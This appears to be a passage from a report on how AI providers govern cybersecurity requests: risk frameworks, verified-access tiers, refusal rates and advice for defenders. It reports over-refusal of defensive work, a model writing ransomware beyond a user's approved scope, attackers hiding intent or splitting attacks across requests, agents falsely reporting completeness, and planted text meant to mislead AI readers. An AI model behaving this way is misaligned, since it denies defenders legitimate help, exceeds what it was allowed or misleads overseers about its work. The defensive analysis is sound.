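|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out if it complied fully | Minimal | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | The harm that could follow if the user were an attacker | Low | Low to medium |
| Technical complexity | The expertise that the answer demonstrates | Practitioner (3 to 10 years' experience) | Practitioner |
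| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Significant | Moderate |
| Expected frequency among legitimate users | How often defenders make such requests | Quite common | Occasional |

The log analysis contributes little to an attack because the attack has already happened. The proof of concept contributes more, since Linder and colleagues count writing an exploit as a significant component of an attack. The proof of concept also has less defensive benefit because it concerns one flaw, while reconstructing a break-in from logs can reveal several weaknesses.

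Technical complexity can count for or against a request. An attacker gains little from an answer that anyone could find with a search engine, but an expert answer may give them an ability they lacked. It can also do this for a defender at a small company with no experts. Frequency matters mostly because refusing a common request affects more people. A rare request is also weak evidence of bad intent, though some legitimate jobs, such as renewing a certificate, are rare too.

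The framework lets each provider decide how much risk to accept. The strictest of the researchers' sample policies allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. The log analysis would pass, and so would the proof of concept if only the engineer's company uses the program. If thousands of companies use it, the proof of concept probably wouldn't pass, because an attacker could use it against all of them. A proof of concept that only crashes the program would carry less risk than one that takes control of it, so the framework can also help a provider decide which part of an answer to leave out.

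Under such a policy, the decision should stay the same when the preamble or an unrelated part of the project's environment changes. This depends on whether software can rate requests as consistently as the policy requires. Linder and colleagues used manual ratings and left automatic rating to later work. They describe the frequency ratings as highly subjective, and their experts sometimes disagreed, for example about how much experience someone needs to extract data from the file in which a Windows network stores its password hashes. An automatic system would also make mistakes, and a request close to the line between low and medium risk could still get different decisions on different runs.

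### Topic, intent and identity

A ban on topics such as exploits and malware could block both requests in the table. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a shorter account from the company behind the framework, argues that such bans can block valuable defensive work. Still, a provider can impose a ban before anyone has fully measured what a new model can do, and an attacker can't get round it by claiming to be a defender. A ban therefore makes sense as a temporary measure, but it is a poor permanent rule for incident responders, who have to handle attack material.

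If the rule depends on stated intent, an attacker can satisfy it with one false sentence. Honest users may not benefit either, since some models refused more often when users claimed authorisation. Stated intent can still reasonably count against a user when it is openly malicious, but a claim of harmless intent shouldn't be enough to unlock dangerous help.

Identity is harder to fake. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* compares verified access to the way banks confirm who a customer is, learn what the customer's normal activity looks like and watch risky customers more closely. However, the user who wrote it found Anthropic's checks weak. After Anthropic approved him in April 2026, Claude Code wrote ransomware for him, which his approval excluded. This is only one person's report, and Anthropic has since replaced that version of the access programme.

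The main objection to identity checks is that they don't show whether the person asking has permission to test a particular system. An intruder could also steal a vetted account. Providers can reduce both risks by requiring strong account security, monitoring use and withdrawing access from anyone who breaks the rules, none of which they can do with an anonymous user.

Judging content alone has its own weakness, because a request to test a server reads the same whether or not its owner agreed. An attacker can also split an attack into many requests that each contribute little. Linder and colleagues suggest combining their framework with identity checks, so that users who pass stricter checks get more permissive rules, and with controls that cover several requests together. This combination seems better than any single rule, and Anthropic and OpenAI have moved towards it by limiting approved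 customers to particular kinds of work.

### Verified access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic replaced its single level of verified access with three tiers on 6 October 2026. OpenAI had divided its programme, Daybreak, into Blue and Red on 10 August.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
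| Anthropic's Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Anthropic's Specialized Access | Authorised attack testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | Organisations and individuals | None |
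| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Advanced security testing and vulnerability research | Organisations | None |

The engineer's proof of concept fits Anthropic's Defense Access. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) lists exploit validation under Red, so she may need OpenAI's higher tier, which individuals can't apply for.

Applicants must meet security and eligibility requirements as well as prove their identity. For Defense Access, Anthropic requires organisations to use a second sign-in step and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it also requires phishing-resistant sign-in methods and no longer accepts long-lived keys. Red Team Access adds background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year,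 employ at least two certified testers and supply evidence such as a recent test report.

OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a paid plan and a physical security key, and doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can apply for subsidised access, but OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns that applying doesn't guarantee money or access.

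These conditions exclude some genuine defenders. In October, Anthropic said it might turn away organisations if it could not confirm their identity or work, or if their legal environment created a risk that they could be forced to hand over access. It also said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Security firms need separate approval to use the model for clients, even if Anthropic has already approved their internal work. OpenAI also restricts Daybreak to internal use and directs firms that serve customers to a partner programme.

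Some restrictions remain after approval. Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, physical damage and election interference, among other things, at every tier. Its filters for other subjects, such as biology, also stay on. OpenAI keeps some of its safeguards too, even under Red.

In Anthropic's test of Opus 5.5 under the Defense Access tier, the filters blocked 46 of 50 attempts at some point and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 of 50, or 68 per cent. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives its success rate without any safeguards as 67.6 per cent, so the failures under Red Team Access probably reflect the limits of the model's ability. The tasks were attacks that Defense Access doesn't cover, so the blocks under that tier aren't evidence of over-refusal. The test didn't measure how often the filters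 interrupt the investigations and malware analysis that Defense Access is for.

The completion rates that Kelly reported come from OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, such as those to chain exploits or bypass a login. Removing the filters under Blue raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate only from 1.5 to 2.0 per cent. This suggests, contrary to Kelly's explanation, that the model itself refuses nearly all of these requests. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber, offered under Red, reached 95.0 per cent. Blue may help much more with the ordinary defensive work for which OpenAI recommends it, but the test doesn't cover that.

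Fewer refusals don't guarantee fuller answers. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding vulnerabilities and writing reports about them. OpenAI believes this was because the Cyber model's reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

Both companies warn that approved users may still meet refusals and blocks. Some of these have simple causes. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off until an administrator enables it, and users of its Codex coding app may have to switch it on there as well. Blue on its own relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6.2 Sol, so a team that upgrades could get more refusals. On Anthropic's API console, an organisation that exceeds its limit on approved users loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

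Users can also lose access through a provider's mistake. OpenAI has admitted that it removed access from some individual Blue accounts because of a technical fault in its verification process. Those users had to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

### Do restrictions help attackers more than defenders?

In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models. Critics argue that attackers don't face the same obstacle. According to CNA, Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and researcher at King's College London, told Reuters in July that restricting defenders while attackers can still get capable models "creates an asymmetric disadvantage".

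In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that providers should make the full security abilities of closed models widely available, while monitoring use and responding rapidly to abuse. He writes that open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, and that attackers can strip out their safety training. He thinks attackers are also unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because a provider's staff can watch and block them. Defenders, he argues, outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their own software before releasing it.

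Tests by the evaluation company Vals support part of this. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED report, says that a Chinese open-weight model from DeepSeek achieved 73 per cent of the objectives in simulated company networks, while GPT-6 Sol, with restricted Daybreak access, achieved 81 per cent. The gap was wider on the harder network, where the DeepSeek model achieved 21 of 31 objectives and GPT-6 Sol achieved 27. Each attempt cost about $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol.

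But a lag of a few months can matter a great deal. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in use in July, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra took control in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. The result still suggests that the newest models can do things that models from a few months earlier may not be able to do, however much an attacker spends.

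Providers also reply that attackers pose as defenders. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, as a case in which attackers used an AI model by hiding their real purpose. Some attackers do use closed models. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. That figure covers only the users Anthropic caught, and doesn't show how many others succeeded or went elsewhere.

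Anthropic and OpenAI both present restriction as a way to give defenders a head start. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the period before strong offensive abilities spread "a defender's window". Project Glasswing's partners, which had early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* notes that the figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners. The figure shows that early access can help the chosen defenders, but it doesn't measure how many more flaws everyone else would have found with the same access.

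Developers can help more defenders without giving them the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can keep steering the model towards harm. A product that returns only a patch or a security alert gives the user much less control. Such a product would suit a company that wants its code scanned and repaired, but it wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, which needed a model to work through an unusual log.

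The case for restricting the newest abilities depends on how long restrictions delay attackers and how much defenders achieve in the meantime. If open-weight models catch up within a few months, Saxe is right that a restriction can't keep an ability from attackers for long. Those months could still be valuable if defenders use them to find and repair flaws, but much of the advantage is lost if most defenders spend them waiting for approval. The case is therefore strong only while verified access is quick and reaches small organisations as well as large ones.

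Saxe's alternative depends on how quickly a provider can notice an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against the institute's network took 15.4 hours, which would leave a monitoring team some time to step in. But an attacker who needs only one answer, such as a working exploit, may get it before anyone reviews the conversation.

### What teams can do

Teams can't change a provider's rules, but they should sort their log of refusals by task, model version and access tier to see which work those rules affect most. When customers report a wrongful block, OpenAI asks for details such as the exact message, the request ID and the time, with secrets removed.

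Security teams need to discover refusals before an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to practise responding to incidents. Teams could include the models in those exercises, for example by replaying the logs and malware from an old incident with the account and settings they would use in a real one. OpenAI suggests a similar check for newly approved customers, who can ask the model for a proof of concept for a known flaw that runs only on their own machine.

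A single success proves little, so the team should repeat each test several times, and again whenever the model, its filters or the team's access changes.

The program that runs the agent should keep its own list of steps to prevent false reports of completeness. It can mark each step as done, partly done, refused, blocked or failed, and treat an empty reply as unfinished. The final report should open with a count, such as "18 of 20 machines checked", and name the two that a person still has to examine. Ordinary software should produce this count, because a model summarising its own work may leave out the steps it skipped. The software can't detect whether an answer is missing necessary detail, so someone still has to check a sample of the answers.

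Applying for verified access early is less trouble than having to get it during an attack. OpenCode obtained Daybreak Blue only after its models had started refusing. Even if Anthropic met its two-day target for Defense Access, a team that applied at the start of a 48-hour attack would get the decision as the attack ended. An individual Daybreak user who loses every way of signing in must wait 48 hours to recover the account, even with a recovery key, so registering a spare security key is worthwhile. After approval, an administrator should switch on the access and test it with a real task.

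Customers who get access to models with fewer safeguards need to run agents more carefully. OpenAI warns that these models carry extra risks of misuse and of acting against their instructions. It advises customers to isolate them from important systems and the open internet, specify which systems they may access and monitor what they do.

A vetted open-weight model is a backup that no provider can withdraw. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), from Cisco Talos, presents this kind of control as a way for defenders to keep pace with attackers who face no restrictions. Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 shows the practical benefit.

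Running such a model well takes money and staff. A large one needs expensive graphics processors, which the team must buy or be able to rent at short notice, and someone has to install updates and keep the system secure. The model may also be less able than the closed one it replaces, so it could miss an intrusion even if it never refuses a question. The team also has to control who can use the model and keep records itself, because no provider is watching for misuse.

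The team should therefore vet the model before an emergency. They should download it from a trusted source, keep a fixed copy and run it on an isolated machine with no access to live systems. Attack material can contain text written to mislead an AI system, so the model shouldn't be able to act on what it reads without approval. The team should also run it through the same tests as the closed models, because open-weight models are also trained to refuse some requests.
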